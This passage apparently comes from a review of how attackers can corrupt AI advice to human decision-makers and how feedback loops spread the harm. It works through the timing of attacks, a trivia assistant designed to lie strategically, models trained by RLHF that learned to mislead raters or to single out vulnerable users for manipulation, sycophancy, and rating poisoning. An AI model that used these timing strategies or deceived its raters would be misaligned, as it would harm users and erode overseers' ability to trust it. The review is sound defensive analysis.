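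Even when simulated users fail about as often as people, they may fail in different ways. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated pupils predicted the difficulty of maths questions well, with correlations reaching 0.75 to 0.82 depending on the school year. But their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions, which is not much better than chance. This is a serious weakness for robustness tests, because an attacker looks for the wrong answer that people will find convincing. Models that were worse at maths tended to make better simulated pupils, which suggests the strongest available model may be a poor choice for the role.

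### Scripted teammates and teams of models

A script gives the evaluator more control. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) introduces the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which puts a model in a small team with a teammate who causes a problem, for instance by pressing the model to take a dangerous shortcut. The teammate speaks only lines that the researchers wrote in advance, so every model faces the same pressure. Other language models choose the next line by classifying each message from the model under test, for example as complying or objecting.

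Across 240 tasks, 18 models scored between 20.2 and 46.6 points lower when the teammate caused trouble than when it behaved well. Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100. The benchmark measures how an AI copes with a difficult teammate, which matters for an adviser that might give in to a user's pressure. It doesn't measure whether the teammate would rely on the AI, because the researchers decided in advance how the teammate could respond.

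Other tests replace the whole human team with language models. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a language model run a simulated nuclear control room while an attacker sends messages, for example posing as the plant's manager. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and 8.7% to 12.1% succeeded, depending on the model.

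These rates are close, but the attacks that worked differed from model to model. Fifty of the 149 attacks worked on at least one model, and none worked on all four. An evaluator who kept only the attacks that worked on one simulated team would have discarded most of those that worked on the others. If results on one language model predict results on another this poorly, they are unlikely to predict well which attacks would work on a human operator.

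The effect of an adviser also depended on which model was running the team. With all the other safeguards on, adding a safety adviser cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but raised it on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues ran each model with only one random seed, so the exact figures may change. The only simulated human is a set of fixed rules for approving risky actions, which the researchers say isn't meant to represent a full human operator.

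### What to check before trusting a user model

A user model should predict the decisions of people whose data were not used to build it, as Li and colleagues' model did. It should also beat crude guesses, such as assuming that a condition makes no difference. Wang and Hu's comparison shows that a simulated user can give plausible answers and still do worse than that guess.

The model should then work on new tasks and under new conditions. The two-step model worked fairly well across Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks and among participants in Britain and Asia, but it was sensitive to what people had heard about the adviser. People who were told the advice was 80% accurate used it more if they believed its source was better at the task. When people were told the same advice was 95% accurate, the estimated effect of this belief was about as large but in the opposite direction. An attacker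 who can alter the stated accuracy might therefore invalidate the evaluator's model.

A model that predicts people's reliance on an AI that makes ordinary errors may not predict their reliance when the AI is under attack. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people each spent 40 rounds defending a simulated computer network against a program that learned where to strike. Automated defenders faced the same attacker. People were more likely to protect the same part of the network again after a success than after a failure, while the automated defenders showed no such pattern. This difference was barely visible in the overall scores, but an attacker who noticed it could predict which parts people would leave unprotected. Participants received no AI advice, so a similar study of reliance would have to add an AI adviser and corrupt its advice.

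A user model has to reproduce how much people differ in their reliance on AI, as well as the average. Suppose that people follow wrong advice half of the time. If each person has an independent 50% chance of following each piece of wrong advice, 97% of people will follow at least one piece out of five. If half of people always follow wrong advice and the other half never do, only 50% will, but an attacker who can identify and target the first half will succeed every time. Simulated users may get these differences wrong even when their averages look right, since *HumanStudy-Bench* found that language models' responses, unlike people's, cluster at extremes.

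A simulation's errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an AI agent solved shopping problems for simulated users and for people in four countries. Among Americans, the gap between simulated and real users, averaged across levels of difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also solved fewer problems for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 39.4% compared with 50.6%. An evaluator who checked the simulation only against speakers of Standard American English would have overestimated its accuracy and missed that the agent served the other group worse.

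## What can an attacker gain by choosing when to strike?

An attacker who can corrupt only a few pieces of advice may do more damage by timing the attacks well. People tend to rely on an adviser more after it succeeds and less after it fails, so an attack they notice tends to make them rely less on later advice. An attacker who wants to mislead people therefore has reason to wait until they trust the adviser, while one who wants to drive them away from a good adviser does best to attack early, when more correct advice remains for them to reject.

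There is little evidence from real people that an attacker gains by choosing when to strike. One experiment suggests that the attacker's choice of cases affects how much people later rely on the AI, but most of the argument about the order of attacks comes from a simulation.

### Attacking the cases people are sure about

In the bird experiment mentioned earlier, Lu, Li and colleagues tried to lower people's reliance on a good classifier (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, 2023). Earlier research suggested that people judge an AI by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. To find such cases, the researchers had 179 people identify birds without help, and assumed that people felt sure about a picture if most of them gave the same answer. They then trained a network to predict from the picture alone whether agreement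 among people would be high or low, and it was 87% accurate. An attacker could use such a network to pick targets among pictures that nobody had labelled.

In the main experiment, online workers identified 26 birds from nine categories. For each picture, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 pictures by altering their pixels. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others they chose the five that people were most likely to feel sure about. They also varied whether the AI named a random wrong species or the species least like the bird in the picture. They did not alter the last ten pictures, and the AI identified all ten correctly.

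The results cover 225 people who passed the attention checks. On the last ten pictures, people who had seen the AI fail on birds they were sure about gave final answers that matched the AI's less often than people who had seen it fail on random birds (p = 0.031). The first group also reported trusting the AI less, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.07). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was different. The particular wrong species the AI had named made no significant difference.

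The AI was right about all ten of these birds, so any final answer that differed from the AI's was wrong. Attacks on confident cases therefore led to more wrong decisions on unaltered pictures. The effect was small, however, with the choice of cases explaining only about 2% of the variation in reliance. The result for switching also leaves some doubt about the cause. A person's final answer can match the AI's because they had already reached it alone, so if one group happened to know birds better, the groups could differ in matching answers but not in switching. The switching measure is also noisier, since it uses only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

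Every participant saw five attacks, so the experiment compares two ways of using them and can't show how much either lowered reliance compared with no attack. "Timing" here means which pictures the researchers attacked, not how early they attacked.

Errors on easy cases may not always reduce reliance on an AI more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work with an AI that generated diagrams. They planted ordinary errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on the easier diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on the harder ones. This may be because people can see a fault in a diagram even if they would have found it hard to draw, whereas someone who doesn't know a bird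 can't tell that the AI has named it wrongly. If so, an attacker who wants to destroy trust needs errors that people will notice, which can occur on hard cases as well as easy ones.

### A program that decides when to attack

Lu and colleagues also built a program that decides before each case whether an attack is worthwhile. It uses the hidden-state model of trust described in the previous section, with two inputs: whether the person is likely to feel sure about the case, and whether the attacker corrupts it. The program infers the person's current trust from the advice they have accepted and rejected so far, then looks up to two cases ahead and picks the action with the higher expected value of

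U = w_a · N_accept + w_r · N_reject − c · N_attack

The three counts are how many pieces of advice the person accepts, how many they reject and how many attacks the attacker makes. Lu and colleagues gave the attacker 0 for each acceptance (w_a) and 0.5 for each rejection (w_r), and varied the penalty for each attack (c) from 0 to 0.3.

The researchers tested this program only on simulated people. For each strategy, 50 simulated people identified 20 birds each, and the researchers repeated this five times. They compared the program with never attacking, always attacking, attacking half the cases at random, and attacking whenever people were likely to feel sure. The program did about as well as always attacking when the penalty for each attack was small, and about as well as never attacking when the penalty was large. It beat all the alternatives when the penalty was in between.

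The test favoured the program because the simulated people followed a hidden-state model fitted to data from the bird experiment, and the program used a model of the same form to predict their behaviour. A real attacker could not be sure that people behave according to the model.

Lu and colleagues then tried a different simulated population, where half were sceptics and the other half accepted most advice unless it was obviously wrong. The program won again, but not by wearing down trust, because each simulated person's probabilities of accepting advice were fixed. When people in the more trusting half were sure about a case, an attack cut their chance of accepting the advice from 90% to 20%. That drop is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the attacker, more than the largest penalty for an attack, even though these people were only rejecting wrong advice. The formula rewards every rejection, including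 those that save people from an error. To measure harm, an evaluator would have to count wrong decisions instead.

### When a single attack does the most damage

The simulation that Fan and colleagues published in 2025 is about the order of attacks. A person faces a series of cases and, in each one, either follows the AI or decides alone. The attacker knows the AI and the person's decision rule completely, and can corrupt the AI's answers but not the person's own judgement. Reliance changes from case to case in two steps:

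r = γ · D + (1 − γ) · I

r*_next = α · r*_current + (1 − α) · r

Here D is how well the AI seemed to do on the last case. I covers everything else, such as the person's self-confidence and the time pressure, and γ sets the balance between the two. The memory weight α determines how much the person's earlier reliance, r*, counts against the newest evidence. The person follows the AI whenever r* is at or above a threshold. The attack score is the average error of the final decisions:

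AS = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, yᵢ′)

where yᵢ is the right answer to case i, yᵢ′ is the final decision and L measures how far apart they are. If decisions are simply right or wrong, the score is the share that are wrong.

Suppose the attacker has one attack, and a single failure is enough to make people stop following the AI for good. Let e_A be the error rate of the AI under attack, e_M its ordinary error rate and e_H the error rate of the person alone. Then

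attack on the first case: AS = (e_A + (n − 1) · e_H) / n

attack on the last case: AS = (e_A + (n − 1) · e_M) / n

The attack itself does the same damage whether it comes early or late. But people decide the other n − 1 cases alone if it comes early, and with the AI's help if it comes late. Waiting therefore does more damage only if people are more accurate than the AI.

In their simulation, Fan and colleagues assume that people are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. If an attack always makes the AI wrong, then over ten cases an attack on the first would lead to 1.9 wrong decisions on average, and an attack on the last to 2.8. With no attack there would be 2.0, so the early attack would actually help people slightly, because they would stop relying on an adviser less accurate than they are. If people were right only 70% of the time, the early attack would lead to 3.7 wrong decisions, and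 the attacker should strike immediately. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that people are not always more accurate, and they vary both accuracies. But hospitals and companies often buy an AI adviser because it is better than their staff at some task, and then the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

### Two attacks, recalculated

With two attacks to spend, Fan and colleagues report that the attacker does best by corrupting the first and last cases, and worst by attacking twice in a row. They attribute this to people regaining trust in between. Their published settings make it possible to check this by hand. Reliance starts at 0.8, the memory weight is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. The AI's apparent performance, D, is 0.3 after an attack and 0.7 after a clean case. Leaving out the other factors, an attack on the first case gives

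0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

The person still follows the AI, because the rule only requires reliance of at least 0.7. A second attack straight afterwards succeeds too, but then reliance becomes

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and the person starts deciding alone. Clean cases raise this to 0.636, then 0.649, then 0.659, but reliance can never get back to 0.70, since each clean case only pulls it towards 0.7. Under these settings, lost trust never returns. Attacking the first and last cases works for a different reason, which is that the person never stops trusting the AI. Reliance lands exactly on the threshold after the first attack and stays there until the last case.

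The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows the expected number of wrong decisions out of ten, again assuming that an attack always makes the AI wrong. Without an attack, the number is 2.0 at each of these thresholds.

| Threshold | Attacks on the first two cases | Attacks on the last two cases | Attacks on the first and last cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
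| 0.65 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.70 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.71 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

If the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.71, the best of these plans does less harm than not attacking at all. At 0.60, timing makes no difference. Human accuracy also matters. With a threshold of 0.70 and people who are right only 70% of the time, attacking the first two cases would cause 4.4 wrong decisions, while attacking the first and last would cause 3.6.

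The claim that attackers should strike rarely is just as sensitive to the threshold. In the main simulation, two attacks out of ten did the most damage, and further attacks either left the damage unchanged or reduced it. The hand calculation is consistent with this for a threshold of 0.70, where three attacks cause at most 3.5 wrong decisions. But a person with a threshold of 0.5 would follow the AI through five attacks in a row, and one with a threshold of 0.3 would follow it through all ten. Fan and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and also found that people with low thresholds were more vulnerable.

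Whether trust can recover depends on how highly people rate ordinary good performance. If a clean case scored 0.85 instead of 0.7, two clean cases would bring reliance from 0.62 back above the threshold. With the score at 0.7, an attacker who waits oddly finds that a good record makes the person trust the AI less, because reliance starts at 0.8 and falls to about 0.72 after eight clean cases.

Fan and colleagues used these fixed scores only to compare plans with two attacks. In the main simulation, they drew the scores at random, between 0.7 and 1 when the person trusts the AI and between 0 and 0.3 when the person distrusts and overrides it. Taken literally, even a successful attack gives the AI a score of at least 0.7, so its performance alone could never lower reliance below the threshold. The paper's description presumably leaves out a step.

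The formulas for the other factors are also debatable. Fan and colleagues write that reliance rises with a task's complexity and may fall when the task becomes overwhelming, but they represent this with a squared term, which cannot rise and then fall. They assume that people rely on AI less when the risk is high, although they cite research in which people became more willing to use it when errors had serious consequences. They describe their behavioural model as simplified. Its main use is to show which facts about people would change the attacker's best plan.

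### Early and late errors in experiments with people

Experiments with ordinary errors offer some evidence on those facts. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. Two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* also showed that the effect of a substantial error on reliance depends on whether it comes early or late.

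If people forgive late errors, an attacker who lets the AI build a good record first could strike several times before they stop following it. Fan and colleagues' settings imply the opposite, because reliance continues after an attack on the first case but not after one on the ninth. The recovery that Kahr and colleagues observed supports the idea that an attacker could strike, wait and strike again. It also means that an attacker who wants people to abandon a good adviser may have to keep making it fail.

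One experiment seems to contradict the idea that late errors matter less. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people play the role of a military operator or a social media moderator and view 14 images labelled by an AI. The AI made either no error or one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 for a mild error in the same position. All significant differences between individual conditions were in the military setting.

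Participants rated their trust after the final image, so those who saw the error last had no chance to see the AI do better afterwards. Their low ratings may reflect this rather than a stronger reaction to late errors. Freel and colleagues also measured trust but not reliance, and in Kahr and colleagues' experiment the two diverged after late errors. Still, the result suggests a way to manipulate trust without changing any of the AI's answers. Anyone who controls the order of the cases could make sure that the AI's errors don't come last, and people might then rate the AI more highly than it deserves.

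The recovery of trust may also slow over time. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people viewed a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust dropped immediately, then rose along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. An attacker waiting to strike again would therefore gain most from the first few clean cases.

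All of these experiments were short, none involved an attacker, and they concerned errors that people could notice. An attacker whose errors stay hidden loses no trust, and so has little need to ration them. But in Fan and colleagues' calculation with fixed scores, every attack lowers reliance, including those that succeed.

### An adversarial teammate in a trivia game

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues tested a planned attack on people in *Learning to Lie*. Twenty-five teams of three university students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players chose a difficulty level, answered the question individually, then saw the AI's answer and discussed it. Each player divided points among the three players and the AI, and the team earned the points placed on those who were right:

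score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of player i's points that went to team member j, and pⱼ is 1 if that member was right and 0 otherwise. The players then learned the correct answer.

For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the last 15 it became adversarial, without the players' knowledge. Before answering, it predicted how the players would divide their points and calculated whether a right or a wrong answer would do the team more damage over the coming rounds. A wrong answer might mislead the team now but would reduce the AI's influence later. When it chose a wrong answer, it gave the same answer as the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong, so the team's most credible member supported the false answer. If all three players were right, the AI gave the right answer too.

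The researchers built two versions of this attacker. One predicted the players' trust with the Beta model from the previous section, extended to several teammates. The other used a small neural network that took as input who had been right over the last five rounds. The 13 teams that faced the neural-network attacker scored significantly less per round than before the attack (p < 0.01). Scores also fell for the 12 teams that faced the Beta-model attacker, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The abstract states that both attackers can effectively harm the team, but the evidence for the Beta-model version is weak.

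The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05), and the quality of their predictions may explain it. The neural network predicted the division of points best. The Beta model did worse than assuming that everyone received equal shares, so the attacker using it planned with a poor model of its targets.

The players did become suspicious under the neural-network attack, giving steadily fewer points to the AI's answer as the rounds went on (p < 0.001 for the trend). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the harm. They also point out that real work rarely provides the immediate feedback the players received. Without it, people would probably take longer to notice the attack, but the attacker would also know less about how they viewed its track record.

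### Was it the strategy or just the wrong answers?

The main comparison is between each team's early and late rounds, so anything else that changed after round ten could have contributed to the difference between them. The questions probably did not contribute. Hard questions made up 47% of the total before the attack and 49% during it, and average accuracy was about 42% before and 45% during. These figures suggest that the players neither faced a harder game nor tired badly, but they cover 375 questions, enough for only 15 of the 25 teams. A group that kept the original AI for all 25 rounds would have shown whether other changes contributed.

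It is harder to rule out that the AI did damage simply by being wrong more often. When the AI is right 75% of the time and the players less than half the time, a drop in the AI's accuracy would lower the team's score even if the errors came at random. If the players are right 45% of the time and give the AI 40% of their points (an invented share), the team earns 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 57% of the available points. If the AI's accuracy drops to 45% and the players don't adjust, the team earns 45%, about a fifth less, without any strategy in the AI's errors.

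Measuring the value of choosing when to lie would have required another group of teams whose AI gave just as many wrong answers, but at random moments. The comparison between the two attackers comes closest, since both tried to harm the team. But if the neural-network version lied more often, that alone could explain why it did more damage. The experiment shows that an adviser that turns hostile can lower a team's score despite discussion and feedback, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the timing of the lies.

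The researchers also replayed the recorded games with four language models in place of the people dividing the points. The models saw the answers, the players' discussion and the record of who had been right in earlier rounds, but not the questions. The attacker's choices depended on that record, not on how anyone divided the points, so the researchers could reuse the recorded lies. All four models scored significantly lower during the attack (p < 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini; p < 0.01 for o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams and the others slightly worse. The two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, but they had scored highest before the attack, so their scores had more room to fall.

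The models' scores fell even though their instructions warned them that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because an AI that is right less often leaves fewer points to win. The replay also provides little evidence about whether language models could stand in for people in such a test. GPT-4o-mini scored noticeably higher when it could read the players' discussion, so some of the resemblance to human teams may come from following what the humans had already worked out.

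## Which feedback loops does a one-off test miss?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session and used an AI adviser that did not change. Over months of use, advice can change the person who receives it and the data that train the next version of the adviser. People may absorb the AI's bias or lose the skill they need to catch its errors. Their decisions may become training labels for the next model, and their approval may train it to be convincing instead of right. These are feedback loops because each change affects later decisions or advice. An attacker might use any of them to make the harm outlast the attack, although most of the evidence concerns ordinary errors or simulations.

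### People who absorb the AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

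The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers are random but 53% are "sad", a network trained to match them will match the most by always answering "sad". The network did this when the researchers trained it on such answers. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same slight bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. An attacker who can skew a few training labels would therefore probably gain most on tasks where people often disagree.

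Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets with the network's help. They gave a first answer to each set, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They had not yet seen the network's answer to a set when they gave their first answer, so their first answers reflect what they had learned from earlier sets. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of 50 sets and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

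Another experiment came closer to an attack, because the researchers deliberately built in the bias. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, and one of three algorithms overstated it by about 25 points. Over 30 cases with this algorithm, people's own estimates shifted upward by about 2 points on average relative to their earlier ones. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks and overestimated by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate by a similar amount. But people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one.

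*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated AI bias amplified people's stereotypes in several samples of English-speaking adults.

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasts. It may fade quickly, since participants in the face experiment corrected their own slight bias with practice before they interacted with the network. So the experiments show that people absorb a planted bias within a session, but not that an attacker could leave a lasting one. A test would record people's unaided judgements before they use the adviser, while they use it and weeks after it is removed, and compare them with the judgements of people who had a clean adviser.

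Without such records, the usual measures of influence can be too low. Suppose someone who would once have estimated 50 has drifted to 55, then sees an AI estimate of 75 and settles on 60. The weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25, but it would be 10/25, or 0.4, if measured from the original 50.

### Doctors who lose practice

An AI adviser that catches most problems may leave people less practised at catching them alone. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who examine the bowel with a camera while AI marks suspicious growths on the video. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer)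 in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Sánchez cautions that the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the drop. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

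| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

In the Norwegian study, neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate, but both results are consistent with a smaller loss.

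Timing may explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. The two studies also counted different things, and a doctor who got worse at spotting growths under 5 mm would look unchanged in the Norwegian data. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes that group's result less certain. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though those doctors may have been improving with experience.

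An attacker could exploit a loss of skill by letting doctors get used to a good adviser and then suppressing its warnings. Neither study tested this, and in both the doctors knew when the AI was off. A doctor who believes the AI is still working may search less carefully, so a silent failure could do more harm than either study suggests. A study by Troya and colleagues, also cited by Pedersen and colleagues, offers a hint of this. In it, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI.

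A long-running test would have to measure doctors' unaided performance both during and after the period in which they use the AI. It would also have to record how much each doctor used the AI and what kinds of patients they saw, and follow similar doctors who never had it. Evaluators could test silent failures on recorded videos, where a missed growth puts no patient at risk.

### Decisions that become training data

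Hospitals often retrain models on recent patients. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can go wrong with a model that predicts which patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment and die as a result. The hospital then records a death, and the next model learns from that record to predict death for similar patients.

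An example with invented numbers shows how the error grows. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, a false-positive rate of 20%. Doctors accept half of these predictions and withhold treatment, and those 90 patients die. The records now contain 190 deaths instead of 100.

The hospital trains a new model on these records and sets its threshold so that it predicts death for 20% of the 810 recorded survivors, or 162. If the model has learned the wrong labels perfectly, it also predicts death for patients like the 90 who died needlessly. Among the next 1,000 similar patients, it would be wrong about 252 of the 900, or 28%, although the hospital had aimed for 20%. In general, if F is the model's true false-positive rate, r the rate the hospital aims for and γ the share of wrong predictions that doctors accept, then

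F_next = γF + r(1 − γF)

The table gives the true false-positive rate with r set at 20%.

| Wrong predictions accepted | First model | Second model | Third model | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 71% |
| All | 20% | 36% | 49% | 100% |

Adam and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation based on records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. Each false alarm that doctors accepted changed a survivor's label to a death before the next round of training. False positives kept rising with each update when doctors accepted every prediction, but rose much more slowly when doctors were sceptical. Retraining on recent patients alone led to more false positives than retraining on all the data, because the older, correct labels limited the rise.

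Common performance measures can hide the damage. In a simulation with one type of model, false positives rose while the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed flat. The model still put patients in roughly the right order but predicted death for more of them. Other measures can even improve. If the first model in the example correctly predicted 70 of the 100 unavoidable deaths, it would appear to have predicted 160 of the 190 recorded deaths, a detection rate of 84% instead of 70%. Adam and colleagues suggest testing for such a rise as a warning sign, though a real improvement in the model could also cause one.

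They describe their simulation as a worst case because it assumes that every accepted false alarm comes true. In practice, many patients wrongly predicted to die would survive. But where the label is a doctor's diagnosis rather than a death, the AI's mistake may enter the records simply because the doctor accepts it.

An attacker could use this loop to make the harm from a brief attack last after the attack ends. Suppose an attack raises the first model's false-positive rate to 60%, doctors still accept half of its wrong predictions, and the hospital stops the attack before retraining. By the formula above, the second model's rate would be 44% instead of 28%. The extra harm would shrink with each further round, but more slowly if doctors trusted the model more. This is an extrapolation, because Adam and colleagues simulated ordinary errors, not attacks.

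Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write repeated retraining as

θ_next = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_now)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for its error and D(θ_now) for the data that arise when people act on the current model. If the error function has a suitable shape and the data do not change too much when the model changes, retraining converges to a "performatively stable" model, which further retraining leaves unchanged.

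A stable model may not have the lowest error. In one of their examples, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the model's prediction. If μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect, retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the model with the lowest error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The lower-error model makes more extreme predictions, which increase the coin's bias and make its flips easier to predict.

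That would be a dangerous goal in medicine. In the last row of the table above, the model ends up predicting death for everyone, so doctors withhold treatment and everyone dies. The model is then stable and perfectly accurate on the data it helped to create. Retraining in smaller steps, one of the methods that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews, would delay this outcome but not prevent it.

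A test that covers retraining therefore needs some cases the model did not influence. Adam and colleagues could calculate the true error rate because they knew each patient's original label, but a hospital can't know whether a patient who died would have survived with treatment. The hospital could instead hide the predictions for a random sample of patients and let doctors treat them as usual. For all other patients, it would have to record the model version, the prediction, the doctor's opinion before seeing it, the treatment and the outcome.

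### Models trained on approval

Developers often train language models to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters can't recognise some errors, training may favour answers that hide them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people considered correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely raised the share that were actually correct.

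When the reward was based on how people had judged similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1%. The researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times and only the argument for it had changed. The trained model learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to run.

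These were small models from 2023, and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. The company's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model, but a trial that measures approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers had felt that something was off.

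Sycophancy may also make people rely more on the AI. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers made users trust, prefer and depend on the AI more. If those users then rate such answers highly, training on those ratings will produce more of them.

Average results can hide the harm if a model misleads only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. If 2% of real users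 were vulnerable, a test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

Unlike those studies, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on the training process. It simulated a malicious user who could only write prompts and rate the replies. After training on ratings that were 10% malicious, a small open model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. In another test, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

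The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False claims about the animal and the news appeared only when very many ratings were malicious, reaching 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of solutions to open-ended programming tasks. A second training method had far smaller effects on the claims about the animal. The researchers did not test a commercial system, which might filter out suspicious ratings.

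They also did not show the corrupted answers to people who had to make a decision. The professional developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment often accepted insecure code from a poisoned assistant, so the attack could plausibly reach real programs. But no study here follows it from the ratings to a person's decision. To do that, evaluators would have to record who gave each rating and which model version learned from it. They would then have to give every new version the same questions with known answers, and record both how often people accept its wrong answers and how much they like that version.

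## What should be measured beyond the model's own error rate?

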